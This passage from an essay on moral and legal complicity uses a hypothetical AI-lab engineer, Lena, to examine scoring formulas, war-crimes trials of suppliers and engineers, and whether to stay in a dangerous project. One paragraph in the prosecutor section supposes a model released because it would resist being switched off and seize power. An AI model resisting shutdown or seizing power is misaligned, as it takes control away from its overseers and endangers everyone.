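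The badness score causes a different problem, because it appears in only one half of the formula. If the release scores 100 for badness instead of 10, Lena's total rises to 45.9, Ines's to 30, Paul's to 20.4 and Marta's to 18. Ines now scores higher than Paul, because his enthusiasm still adds only 2.4. Under this formula, the worse the wrong, the less it matters whether a contributor wants to go ahead with it. That seems backwards, since wanting to risk everyone's life is surely worse than wanting to risk a few people's money.

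The canteen cook shows what can happen when the badness score is low. Suppose he heard the speech and agrees with all of it, so he gets 0.6 for responsibility, 0.01 for contribution and 10 for shared purpose. With badness at 10, his total is 6.06, which is higher than Lena's even though he only cooks lunch and agrees with the speech. Lepora and Millum think shared aims can be enough for complicity. They would call a man who joins a neo-Nazi party complicit in the violence it incites even if he does nothing to help, because his membership signifies that he shares its goals. But the cook's job doesn't show what he thinks of AI.

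Their article also suggests a partial repair. It makes the wrong of complicity depend on how bad the principal act is and how complicit the person is, through both assistance and shared intention. Badness would then multiply shared purpose as well as contribution, so changing the number chosen for badness would no longer change the ranking. The cook would still rank above Lena unless someone lowered the weight of shared purpose, and the formula gives no basis for choosing one weight over another.

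There may be no single correct weight to give each factor in complicity. In *Weight(s) of complicity*, Walker and London (2018) discuss aid organisations that must decide whether to work where others may exploit their help. These organisations risk contributing to harm, damaging their own integrity and losing public trust. Walker and London doubt that there is a single ethically best way to reconcile these concerns, and suggest that a community of organisations that weigh them differently might do better than one whose members all use the same framework. Similarly, Lena's colleagues could agree on every fact about Paul and still reasonably disagree about how much his enthusiasm adds to his blame.

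The formula is still useful because it makes people say where they disagree. Someone who thinks Marta is more complicit than Lena has to claim that Marta's 0.3 for knowledge is too low, that the 0.6 for how much her paper mattered is too low, or that Lena's scores are too high. Each claim needs different evidence. Without the formula, the two sides might just repeat that Marta is an academic or that Lena is well paid.

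### What critics have said

A reviewer of *On complicity and compromise* in Ethics & International Affairs notes the book's "penchant for formulas" and finds the framework "a bit clunky", but thinks it will help people think through a predicament. The Journal of Medical Ethics published several responses to the book. Calain (2016), in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*, praises its precision and connects it with research on humanitarian workers, some of whom are distressed by a sense of complicity. Marks (2017), in *The ethics of compromise*, chose not to respond to the précis.

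Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, raises more serious objections, though to the theory's application rather than its arithmetic. He accepts that it can be right to contribute to a wrong without sharing its purpose if one can reasonably expect to reduce the victims' suffering. But he doubts that a doctor can do this for a prisoner undergoing CIA-style psychological torture. This torture is meant to make the victim regress until his stated wishes are no longer authentically his. The authorities would not let any one doctor get to know him. They also control the situation so completely that a doctor couldn't act independently even if she knew what was good for him.

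In their reply, again titled *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin call their commentators' cautions "well taken". They argue that a doctor who turns away a victim because the victim can't decide for himself abandons him and leaves him with no alternative. Her refusal might even reinforce the torturers' message that he is helpless, which would be a form of complicity. This is a good answer to Shue's point about the victim's wishes, but it doesn't give the doctor more freedom to act. Ines could also lack that freedom, since a score for her contribution doesn't show whether the chief would let her act on what she finds.

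The philosopher Peter French objects that causing part of an outcome doesn't by itself make a person responsible for it, particularly when the outcome depends on what others later decide. Lepora and Goodin's knowledge conditions address part of this objection, because "should have known" covers only what the person could have found out. Marta would score zero if nobody could have foreseen her method's use when she published it.

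### Mistakes in scoring

A job far from the harm can matter more to it than a job close by. The employee who puts the model online is closest to the danger, but any of his colleagues could do it instead. Marta's paper is years away from the release, yet several routes to the harm depend on it. Lepora and Goodin count distance in a contributor's favour because it makes the result less certain, so it should count for little when the later steps are almost sure to follow. Another person's free choice doesn't automatically reduce blame either. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* compares a man who brings about a killing through someone else with a man who fires the gun himself, and argues that this difference alone doesn't make the first man less to blame. However, both men intend the death, unlike Lena, who doesn't intend anyone to die.

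Another mistake is to score one fact several times. If Lena became head of her team, people might raise her scores for knowledge, planning and shared purpose, even though the promotion may only have given her a seat at the planning meeting. It is also a mistake to read the totals as shares of a fixed amount of blame, since Marta's 1.8 doesn't reduce Lena's 5.4.

People with the same job title can also differ in how complicit they are. Lepora and Millum imagine two psychologists who each examine a prisoner and write in records that they know his torturers will read. One reports that he is extremely afraid of spiders, the other only that he has an anxiety disorder. Both reports are correct, but the torturers could learn from the first to put spiders in his cell. Two recruiters at Lena's laboratory might differ in a similar way if one tells candidates what the chief said in his speech and the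 other lets them find out after they have moved house.

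## How courts have judged suppliers and engineers of mass killing

A criminal court must convict or acquit each defendant, whether recruiter or engineer, and it considers degrees of complicity only at sentencing. Lawyers call helping with someone else's crime *aiding and abetting*. To prove it, a prosecutor usually has to show that the other person committed the crime, that the accused's help had a real effect on it, and that the accused had the required state of mind while helping. Lawyers still dispute what that state of mind should be. Since 1946 courts have applied these tests to people who killed no one themselves but sold pesticide, sat on a company's board, shipped chemicals or paid off armed groups.

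### The firm that sold Zyklon B

Zyklon B was a pesticide made almost entirely of prussic acid. The German army used it to kill lice in its barracks, and the SS used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The Hamburg firm Tesch & Stabenow had the exclusive right to sell it east of the Elbe. In March 1946 a British military court tried three of the firm's men for supplying the gas while knowing what the SS did with it. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) sets out the evidence. Bruno Tesch owned the firm. His deputy, Karl Weinbacher, could sign for it in almost any matter and ran it while Tesch travelled, sometimes 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist and the firm's senior gassing technician, fumigated ships and checked that delousing chambers worked.

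The evidence that Tesch knew about the gassing came from his staff. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, testified that in autumn 1942 he had read one of Tesch's travel reports in the files. According to Sehm, army officers had told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and Tesch had proposed gassing Jews in closed rooms instead, as one does with vermin, and had offered to train the SS. Sehm copied this down, showed the copy to a friend, and burnt it the next day on the friend's advice. One stenographer remembered a report that the gas could kill people, but nothing about a meeting with officers. Another said that Tesch had told her about the gassing and had seemed as shocked as she was.

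Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer argued that selling a product with lawful uses was not a war crime, and that a careful man was unlikely to leave a state secret where any typist could read it. The second argument has some force, but if it is right, three employees were lying or mistaken about much the same thing.

No witness testified that Weinbacher knew the gas was being used to kill people. The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the three officers on the bench, said that the case against him rested on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm". All incoming orders went through Weinbacher's hands, according to Tesch's statement in The National Archives, and he earned a commission on profits. The question was whether such a man could have overlooked the deliveries to Auschwitz, which by the prosecution's account reached nearly two tons a month in early 1944. His lawyer replied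 that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the amount needed to murder a million people would not have stood out among the ordinary orders. The argument is horrible, but it is fair as a point about evidence, because the size of an order is a poor guide to its use.

The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and sentenced them to death, and the British hanged both men. Their lawyers had pleaded that the SS put Tesch under enormous pressure and would have achieved its aims without him, and that it would have handed Weinbacher to the Gestapo if he had refused.

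The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had told the officers to ask whether he could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz, because if he couldn't, he would not be guilty however much he knew. Influence mattered because the charge was supplying the gas, and someone who can neither send it nor hold it back contributes nothing to the supply and only knows about a crime that others commit. Gardner, who thinks every accomplice must make a difference through the principal, would presumably agree.

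The officers gave no reasons for their verdict, so they may have doubted that Drosihn knew what the gas was used for. An exhibition panel by Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017) supports the explanation that they acquitted him for lack of influence, since it says nobody could prove he had any over sales. It also says that he had taught courses for the SS, which he denied on oath, and that he returned to the firm as a partner. If he did teach the SS to handle the gas, he helped them in a way the charge didn't cover.

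Weinbacher's lawyer asked why his client was on trial when Sehm and one of the stenographers, who said they had known about the killing, were only witnesses. Under the judge advocate's test, those two would not have been guilty, because neither could have stopped a delivery. The test is lenient, because it requires nothing of a bookkeeper who learns that his employer is supplying murderers, as long as he only keeps the books.

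### Why the IG Farben judges acquitted

Tesch's firm was an agent for Degesch, which controlled the sale of Zyklon B. The chemical combine IG Farben owned 42.5% of Degesch, and three Farben managers, Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hörlein and Carl Wurster, sat on Degesch's administrative committee. PHDN lists them among the 24 Farben managers whom American prosecutors brought to trial in Nuremberg. One was too ill to continue, and the judges delivered their verdict on the others in July 1948.

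The judges in the IG Farben trial had no doubt that Degesch had supplied large quantities of Zyklon B or that the SS had used it for mass murder. But they found that the defendants Mann, Hörlein and Wurster had no persuasive influence over how Degesch was run and no significant knowledge of what its customers did with the gas. They reasoned that large shipments to the camps did not prove such knowledge, because any place where the authorities crowded people together without proper sanitation would need insecticide. Degesch's manager, Gerhard Peters, had learned the truth from the SS officer Kurt Gerstein, but Gerstein had sworn him to secrecy, and the prosecution could not show that Peters had told the Degesch committee on which the three defendants sat.

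The Hamburg court was apparently willing to infer knowledge from large deliveries and a businessman's habits, but the Nuremberg judges were not. The positions of the accused explain part of the difference. Tesch ran a small firm whose second-largest customer, according to the prosecutor, was Auschwitz. For the Farben managers, Degesch was a minor holding whose committee rarely dealt with individual orders. Weinbacher's conviction is harder to reconcile with the Nuremberg judgment. The evidence that he knew was entirely indirect, and judges as cautious as those in the Farben trial might well have acquitted him.

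This caution makes a director who receives only summaries harder to convict than a deputy who opens the post, although the director has more power to stop the sales. A rule against willful blindness would cover a director who suspected something and deliberately avoided asking, but a prosecutor would still need evidence of the suspicion.

The judges convicted 13 of the managers on other charges, chiefly plunder and the use of slave labour, and the longest sentences were eight years. Many of the accused pleaded that the government had imposed both production quotas and forced labourers on them. The judges accepted this plea of necessity from managers who had only done what the state required. They rejected it for five who had taken the initiative, including Otto Ambros and Walter Dürrfeld, who had helped to build the company's factory beside Auschwitz. Judge Paul Hebert dissented because he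 thought the company had cooperated willingly and the plea excused far too many people. When a company says its rivals or its government left it no choice, one can likewise ask whether it ever did more than they demanded.

West German courts later convicted Peters twice, but he was acquitted at a third trial in 1955 because nobody could prove that the gas he had supplied through Gerstein had killed anyone. Peters had known far more than the committee, yet he was acquitted for much the same reason that Gardner doesn't count the burglars' unneeded lookout as an accomplice.

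### The engineers of Topf and Sons

Drosihn was acquitted, but technicians can be punished even when someone else signs the contracts, as the case of the engineers at Topf and Sons, a company in Erfurt, shows. Topf built the ovens, with 46 chambers for burning bodies, for the four large crematoria at Birkenau, and the ventilation for the gas chambers in two of those crematoria. Kurt Prüfer designed the ovens and dealt with the SS on site. Karl Schultze was responsible for the ventilation, Fritz Sander was Prüfer's superior, and Gustav Braun managed production.

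Soviet officers arrested all four in March 1946. The historian Gerald Fleming found the records of their interrogations in a Moscow archive and published extracts in 1993. In these records Prüfer admits that he had known since the spring of 1943 that the SS was gassing innocent people and burning them in his ovens. He said he had carried on because he had a contract with the firm, the work was important to the state, and the Gestapo would have killed him if he had stopped. In 1942 Sander, without being asked, designed an oven for burning corpses continuously and applied for a patent on it. He told his interrogators that he had felt bound as a German engineer to use his skills for the war, and compared himself to someone who designs military aircraft.

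Sander died in custody the same month. In April 1948 the Soviet authorities sentenced the other three to 25 years in labour camps without a public trial. Prüfer died in a camp in 1952, and Schultze and Braun went home in 1955. The brothers Ludwig and Ernst Wolfgang Topf had owned the company. Ludwig killed himself in May 1945, and Ernst Wolfgang moved to the west, where no court convicted him.

The confessions to Soviet interrogators are weak evidence because the prisoners had no lawyers and their interrogators also wrote the record. But the company's letters survive too. In March 1943 Topf wrote to the Auschwitz building office about instruments for detecting traces of prussic acid in a crematorium, and burning bodies does not require such instruments. Historians have found no sign that the Gestapo threatened Topf's engineers, and fear would not easily explain Sander's patent application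 anyway.

Prüfer had no more authority than Drosihn to decide which customers his employer served. But Drosihn's work was separate from the sale of the gas, while Topf sold the ovens that Prüfer designed. If Prüfer had been asked the judge advocate's question about influence, he would have had a poor answer, because Topf could not have delivered such ovens without someone to design them.

### Trials held by the victors

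The victors ran all these proceedings except the West German trials of Peters, and this affected the charges and the choice of defendants as well as the choice of judges. The Hamburg trial lasted eight days, and its charge concerned only "allied nationals", so it formally left out German Jews whom the SS had killed with the same gas. No court tried the crews who burned Dresden or the scientists who built the atomic bomb, so a German chemist could fairly complain that the law on supplying weapons applied to only one side.

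The complaint may show that other people should also have stood trial, but it does not make Tesch innocent. Drosihn and ten of the Farben managers were acquitted, which would have been unlikely if the British and Americans had settled the verdicts beforehand. There is no similar evidence of fairness in the Soviet proceedings against the Topf engineers, so their outcome shows how one state treated the engineers but has little value as a precedent. A more important test of the principle is whether a country's courts also apply it to their own citizens, decades after a war in which that country took no part.

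### Frans van Anraat

Thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical used in dyeing textiles, is one chemical step from mustard gas. Between 1984 and 1988, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought more than 1,100 tons of it in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq. Saddam Hussein's forces dropped mustard gas on Iranians and Iraqi Kurds, and the attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of civilians. Dutch prosecutors charged van Anraat with complicity in war crimes and genocide.

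The Court of Appeal in The Hague did not believe Van Anraat's claim that he had thought the chemical was for the textile industry. It found that from 1986 at the latest he knew that Iraq was turning his deliveries into mustard gas and would use the gas in its war, according to NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands* (2009), a press report on the final ruling. From then on he was knowingly selling a useful product to a customer who was killing people with it, which Tesch had denied doing.

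Van Anraat also argued that the attacks would have happened without him. Roel van Rossum, the presiding judge at the first trial, said that this was not a defence (Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*). Under Dutch law, it is enough that an accomplice's help made the crime easier, even if the help was not indispensable (International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*).

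Van Anraat was much harder to replace than most people who use this excuse. He supplied at least 38% of the thiodiglycol that reached Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Other suppliers had stopped by 1984 as international pressure grew, and from 1985 the regime depended on him alone. The Court of Appeal reasoned, in a passage reprinted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), that Iraq's use of the gas therefore depended on his deliveries "to a decisive extent if not totally". His importance strengthened the case against him and counted towards a long sentence, though the law would have allowed a conviction without it.

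Both courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a supplier can know that his customer gasses people in a war without knowing that the customer has this intent. According to the Taipei Times (2005), the first court said that nobody could prove van Anraat had known the chemicals would be used for genocide, and that he had delivered them before the mass attack on Kurdish villagers. The European court's summary instead cites a lack of proof that he had genocidal intent himself. That requirement would be much stricter, since few merchants share their customers' hatreds. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn’t Genocide* (2007) quotes the more usual test, under which an accomplice need only know of the principal's intent.

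The Court of Appeal avoided deciding which standard of knowledge applied. Some international judgments require the accomplice to have known of the genocidal intent, while Dutch law requires only that he knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of it. The court held that the evidence did not meet even the lower standard. Van der Wilt notes in *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* that the two courts reached the same verdict through significantly different reasoning.

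| Court | Date | War crimes | Genocide | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District Court, The Hague | December 2005 | Guilty | Not guilty | 15 years |
| Court of Appeal, The Hague | May 2007 | Guilty | Not guilty | 17 years |
| Supreme Court | June 2009 | Upheld | Not at issue | 16 years 6 months |

Van Anraat's first sentence was the maximum, and van Rossum said that even this was not enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Man Sentenced in Chemical Sale to Iraq* (2005). The Court of Appeal could impose a longer one because it treated the deliveries as repeated offences, which raised the limit to 20 years. The Supreme Court cut the sentence by six months only because the proceedings had taken too long. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights rejected van Anraat's complaint that the Dutch courts had no jurisdiction and that the law was too vague.

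The first court ordered Van Anraat to pay damages to several victims, but the Court of Appeal found their claims too complicated for a criminal trial, and the Supreme Court agreed. This settled his punishment but left undecided whether he had to compensate the victims.

### Whether the accomplice must want the crime

The Court of Appeal in The Hague concluded that van Anraat had acted "exclusively in pursuit of large gains" and had no sympathy with the regime's aims. These findings did not affect its verdict, but they might have led the International Criminal Court to acquit him.

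Under customary international law, which judges derive from what states do and accept as binding, someone who knowingly helps with a crime can be guilty without wanting it to happen. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated the rule in its 1998 *Furundžija* judgment, relying partly on the Zyklon B case. The accomplice must give practical help, encouragement or moral support that substantially affects the crime, and must know that it assists the crime. The tribunal added that he need not know exactly which crime the perpetrator intends, as long as he is aware that one of several will probably be committed and one of them then is.

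The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which includes providing the means for it. In the 2016 *Bemba* case, which concerned bribed witnesses, the trial judges read this to mean that an accomplice must aim to make the offence easier, and that knowing he does so is not enough. On this reading, a trader who knows what his customer is doing but is indifferent to it would escape liability.

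A prosecutor could reply that a sole supplier isn't indifferent. The more mustard gas Iraq fired, the more thiodiglycol it had to buy, so van Anraat had a financial interest in its use. But a person can profit from something without aiming at it, as an undertaker does from deaths. The prosecutor could also use Article 25(3)(d) of the statute, which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose and requires only that the contributor know the group intends to commit the crime. It is odd that an indifferent trader could be liable under this paragraph but not under the one before it, and lawyers disagree about how much the purpose test still matters if prosecutors can avoid it so easily.

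Courts have also disagreed about whether the help must be aimed at the crimes. Momčilo Perišić, chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, had sent officers, weapons and supplies to the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. A trial court of the Yugoslav tribunal sentenced him to 27 years in prison. In February 2013 the appeal judges acquitted him, because help from a distance had to be *specifically directed* at the crimes, and his might have been meant for the Bosnian Serbs' war effort in general. They had reason to worry about a rule that required only knowledge of the crimes. States often arm allies whose soldiers commit some crimes, and such a rule could make many defence ministers liable for war crimes.

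The problem with requiring "specific direction" is that almost any supplier can deny that he directed his help at crimes. Weapons can be used in both lawful and unlawful fighting, so a general who knows that his shells are landing on a market can say that he sent them for the front. Seven months after the *Perišić* decision, the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow it. The court upheld a 50-year sentence against Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supported rebels notorious for murder, rape and mutilation. In January 2014, in the *Šainović* case, a differently composed panel of the Yugoslav tribunal's own appeals chamber ruled that specific direction had never been part of customary law. The tribunal declined to reopen Perišić's case, so he stayed free.

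The prevailing test in customary international law is whether the accused knew he was assisting the crime and whether his help had a substantial effect on it. Specific direction, meaning that the help was aimed at the crime, matters mainly as evidence of those two things. If a supplier adapted his product to the crime, it is easier to believe that he knew about it and that his help mattered.

### Lafarge and Cisco

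The French cement maker Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war. In 2013 and 2014 it paid nearly €5.6 million to armed groups, including Islamic State, for safe passage and raw materials. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company and eight individuals of financing terrorism, according to Swissinfo's *Lafarge appeals conviction for financing terrorism*. The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum, and imposed a customs fine of €4.57 million on the company jointly with four former executives. The former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, said nobody had told him about the payments. The judges didn't believe him and sentenced him to six years. His former deputy, Christian Herrault, and Bruno Pescheux, who ran the Syrian branch, each received five years, and the other sentences ranged from 18 months to seven years. *Francuska cementna kompanija Lafarge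 žalit će se na presudu za finansiranje terorizma* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026) reports that all nine defendants have appealed, so the convictions are not final.

Unlike complicity, the French offence of financing terrorism doesn't require that a terrorist act follow. It is enough to provide money knowing that it is meant for such acts. The prosecutors therefore didn't have to trace a payment to a particular killing, whereas the Frankfurt prosecutors had to do so with Peters's gas.

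A second French investigation of Lafarge, for complicity in crimes against humanity, was still open at the time of the verdict, according to The Whistler's *Lafarge Convicted Of Financing ISIS, Other Terror Groups* (2026). France's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company can be complicit if it knew that the principals were committing or about to commit such crimes and its help made the crimes easier to commit. The company need not share the principals' aims, and a commercial motive is no defence. In the United States, Lafarge pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist groups and paid $778 million.

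Of these cases, *Cisco Systems v. Doe* comes closest to the work of software engineers, but it gives the least indication of how courts would judge them. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco designed the "Golden Shield", a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find and torture believers. They also alleged that engineers in San Jose built features for identifying Falun Gong members from patterns in their internet use. Cisco denies wrongdoing, and no court has tested the allegations at trial. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead and held that a company can be liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to such abuses.

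On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). It held by six votes to three that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the 1789 Alien Tort Statute, because that power belongs to Congress. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, doesn't cover those who aid the torturer. Only Justice Sotomayor disagreed with this second result. The majority didn't consider whether Cisco knew what the system was for or whether knowledge would have been enough to make it liable.

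The ruling has largely ended foreign victims' ability to sue American companies for helping governments abuse them, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026). But the ruling concerns suits for damages. An engineer who knowingly helped with torture could still face prosecution under federal criminal law, if a prosecutor chose to bring the case.

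### What a prosecutor would lack in Lena's case

Suppose a prosecutor has a recording of the chief's speech and proof that Lena's methods went into every model the laboratory released. This evidence shows that Lena helped the chief, but he has not committed a crime that she could have assisted. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder or enslavement, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Genocide requires intent to destroy a protected group. A man who exposes everyone to a 1% risk, and who would accept the result, is not attacking civilians in this sense, even if what he does is very wrong.

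Her state of mind would not meet the legal standard either. *Furundžija* would require her to be aware that replacement will probably happen, and she believes it is improbable. She would probably not meet even the lower Dutch standard. In 2005 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on a man with HIV who had unprotected sex. It held that, although infection would have been a grave harm, the chance of it was not, in general, considerable enough for the law to treat him as having intended it. Estimates of the risk from a single act of that kind are usually 1% or less. Criminal courts consider how likely the harm was and give little weight to how many people it would affect, so they are poorly suited to judging a small chance of killing everyone.

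Evidence that the laboratory's customers were already committing crimes would change Lena's legal position. Suppose an army buys the model and uses it to choose which villagers of a minority to kill, and an internal report names the villages. Before Lena reads the report, she is in roughly the same position as Mann and Hörlein. If she reads it and continues her general work on training, she has knowledge of the crimes, and the dispute would be over whether her methods had a substantial effect on the killings. The *Perišić* judges would probably have acquitted her. If she then makes the model run faster on the army's own machines at her manager's request, she has adapted her work to the crime and would be at serious risk of conviction under almost any test except one that requires purpose. Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute might still apply to her.

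The other sort of evidence would show that the chief had gone from accepting replacement to bringing it about by force. Minutes of a meeting might record that he ordered a model's release because it would resist being switched off and could seize power from people who refused to give it up. A prosecutor wouldn't have to wait for the disaster, because the Rome Statute also covers people who assist an attempted crime, once the principal has taken a substantial step towards it. Lena's own 1% would then matter less than whether she had seen the minutes before she handed over her code. Unlike Sehm, who burnt his note the day after he wrote it, Lena gave a friend a dated list of the events that would make her stop. If one of them happened and she carried on, the prosecutor could use the list as evidence against her.

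## Staying in a dangerous project in order to moderate it

No court is likely to convict Lena for staying at the laboratory, and she may think staying is better than leaving. If she leaves, a less careful engineer might take her job. Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, which only the companies that build them can give. Someone on the inside can also argue for a delay or ask for another test. People who give these reasons are claiming that the project is less dangerous with them in it, which may or may not be true. This goes further than claiming that someone else would do the work anyway.

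### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of this kind in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to go out to work, which makes it hard to look after their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a young chemist with no such scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously. He admits that he is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

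A utilitarian should tell George to accept the job. His family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. He would hate the work, but a utilitarian can't give his unhappiness much weight, because on her view he would feel guilty about doing the right thing.

Williams replies that this argument treats George's opposition to the weapons as one more preference to add to the total. George has built his life around convictions like this one, and the utilitarian asks him to drop it because, given other people's plans, doing so gives a higher total. Williams thinks this cuts George off from the convictions behind his actions, and so attacks his integrity. It also ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he does, as opposed to what he fails to stop others from doing.

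The people the weapons would kill might not care much about George's integrity, and critics have called refusals like his self-indulgent. Williams replied in a later essay that this charge applies to a man who refuses in order to keep his own hands clean. George may not be thinking about himself, since he objects to the weapons. This defends his motive but doesn't help the people who would be killed if his more zealous rival took the job.

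Williams thought other considerations sometimes outweigh integrity. In his companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should. Jim would be done in a minute and would know how many people he had saved, whereas George would spend years making weapons and might never find out how much he had slowed the research.

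The older chemist's argument also works only if George is less useful to the laboratory than his rival would be. Lena has the same difficulty, and working badly on purpose would require the daily deception that Glover warned about. She would instead need some influence over what other people do with her work.

### Compromise and the lesser evil

Lepora and Goodin hold that an act can be complicit, and to that extent wrong, and still be the right thing to do overall. One of their examples is the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 Rwandan genocide, where some of the killers took control and used the aid to regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out late that year, while other sections stayed into 1995 because sick refugees depended on them. Those who stayed could admit that they were helping murderers and still defend staying because of the patients they treated.

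A *compromise* means agreeing to something one thinks wrong in order to get something better than the alternative. When two parties compromise, each gives something up. George would get a salary, but the laboratory would concede nothing about the weapons, so he would be complicit without having compromised with it. If Lena tells her chief that she will stay only if the laboratory retests every model after its final month of training, and he agrees, they have compromised. If she stays without getting any concession from the laboratory, only she has given something up.

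In "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" (1964), Hannah Arendt answered Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis and later said they had prevented worse. The weakness of their argument, she wrote, is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". Her example was the Nazis' persecution of the Jews, which proceeded in stages. Officials accepted each measure on the grounds that refusing would make matters worse, until nothing worse could have happened.

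Arendt's argument is too strict as a ban on ever choosing the lesser evil, since the doctors in Zaire did not forget who ran the camps. But she accurately describes how a person's standard of comparison can slip. An official who compares each measure with the next worse one will always find a reason to stay, whereas he might have left if he had compared it with what he was willing to accept when he started. She also thought that leaders need their subordinates' support more than those subordinates suppose, and that a dictator would be helpless if enough people withheld it. This does not help George, whose rival is ready to take the job immediately, but it may apply to a laboratory whose specialists are hard to replace.

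### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it (*exit*) or complain and try to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty* makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. But leaders listen more carefully to a critic who might leave. An engineer who has privately decided never to resign has given up much of her influence, especially if her manager can tell.

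Exit also does less for Lena than for a dissatisfied customer. A customer who stops buying a bad brand of toaster no longer has to put up with it, but if the laboratory ended the world, Lena would die whether or not she still worked there. Hirschman noticed that, for this reason, people inside an organisation that harms the public can feel more strongly that they must stay to prevent the worst as its behaviour deteriorates. Leaving therefore becomes harder the longer they put it off.

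He had in mind American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, described how their superiors tamed them by making them official dissenters. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and their superiors feel they had heard the other side. Everyone knew in advance what the doubters would say, and President Johnson is supposed to have greeted one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

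If Lena takes good news as proof that her influence is working and bad news as proof that the laboratory needs her, nothing could count as a reason to leave. She may still be right to stay, but this reasoning can't show it.

### Two records from Nazi Germany

Kurt Gerstein, the SS officer who told the manager of Degesch about the gassings, was a mining engineer and a devout Protestant whom the Gestapo had arrested for sending out banned church pamphlets. He joined the SS in 1941, by his own account to find out what it was doing, after the Nazis had murdered his sister-in-law in their programme of killing psychiatric patients. The SS put him to work on disinfection. In August 1942, on a mission to deliver prussic acid, he watched guards at Belzec kill a trainload of Jews with engine exhaust.

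On the train back to Berlin, Gerstein met a Swedish diplomat, Göran von Otter, told him everything and begged him to alert the Allies. Otter reported it to his superiors, who did not pass it on until after the war. Gerstein also told German churchmen and a Dutch friend with contacts in the resistance, but the papal nuncio's staff turned him away. He said he had got rid of the acid he was carrying. Yet invoices in his name show he ordered more than two tons of Zyklon B for Auschwitz and Oranienburg in the first half of 1944. He claimed he had kept the gas from being used on people, but nobody has been able to confirm this.

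Gerstein is not known to have stopped a single transport, but in 1945 he wrote a report for his French captors that prosecutors at Nuremberg used as evidence of the murders. That July, guards found him hanged in his cell in a Paris prison. In 1950 a denazification court in Tübingen accepted that he had resisted and had risked his life, but still classed him among the "tainted". It reasoned that after Belzec he should have done everything he could to avoid becoming a tool of mass murder, and that he had not tried every way out. The premier of Baden-Württemberg rehabilitated him in 1965.

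Gerstein's biographer, Saul Friedländer, thought the court had in effect condemned him because his efforts were useless, and that they were useless largely because so few other Germans did anything similar. This is a fair complaint if Gerstein had to make the deliveries in order to keep warning people. But by the end of August 1942, his access to the SS had already given him most of what he needed. Someone who joins to witness something has a much weaker reason to stay once he has seen it and told people.

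Ernst von Weizsäcker was the senior official at the German Foreign Office from 1938 to 1943. At his trial in Nuremberg, he argued that he had stayed to prevent war and then to help end it. There was some truth in this. His circle passed warnings to the British, and in September 1938 he helped draft the proposal that became the Munich Agreement. The agreement averted Hitler's imminent invasion of Czechoslovakia, but it also gave him part of the country without a fight, and he started the Second World War a year later.

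In March 1942 the SS asked whether the Foreign Office objected to deporting 6,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz. A subordinate drafted a reply saying that the ministry had no misgivings, and Weizsäcker changed this to say that it raised no objection. He later said that he had not known what awaited people at Auschwitz, and that he had needed to keep his post to work for peace.

The judges believed much of what he said about the war. They acquitted him over the attack on Poland, and in December 1949 they set aside his conviction over Czechoslovakia and cut his sentence from seven years to five. But they upheld his conviction over the deportations. They held that nobody may consent to murder in the hope of one day getting rid of the chief murderer, because the murder is happening now and getting rid of him is "but a future hope". The American authorities released him in 1950.

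Each court accepted that the man it judged had opposed the regime, but still held him responsible for what he had handled. An AI company isn't the SS, and Lena can resign without fearing for her life. But if her best reason for staying is something she hopes to do later, she should recognize that she is certain to help the project in the meantime.

### Joining a company one thinks dangerous

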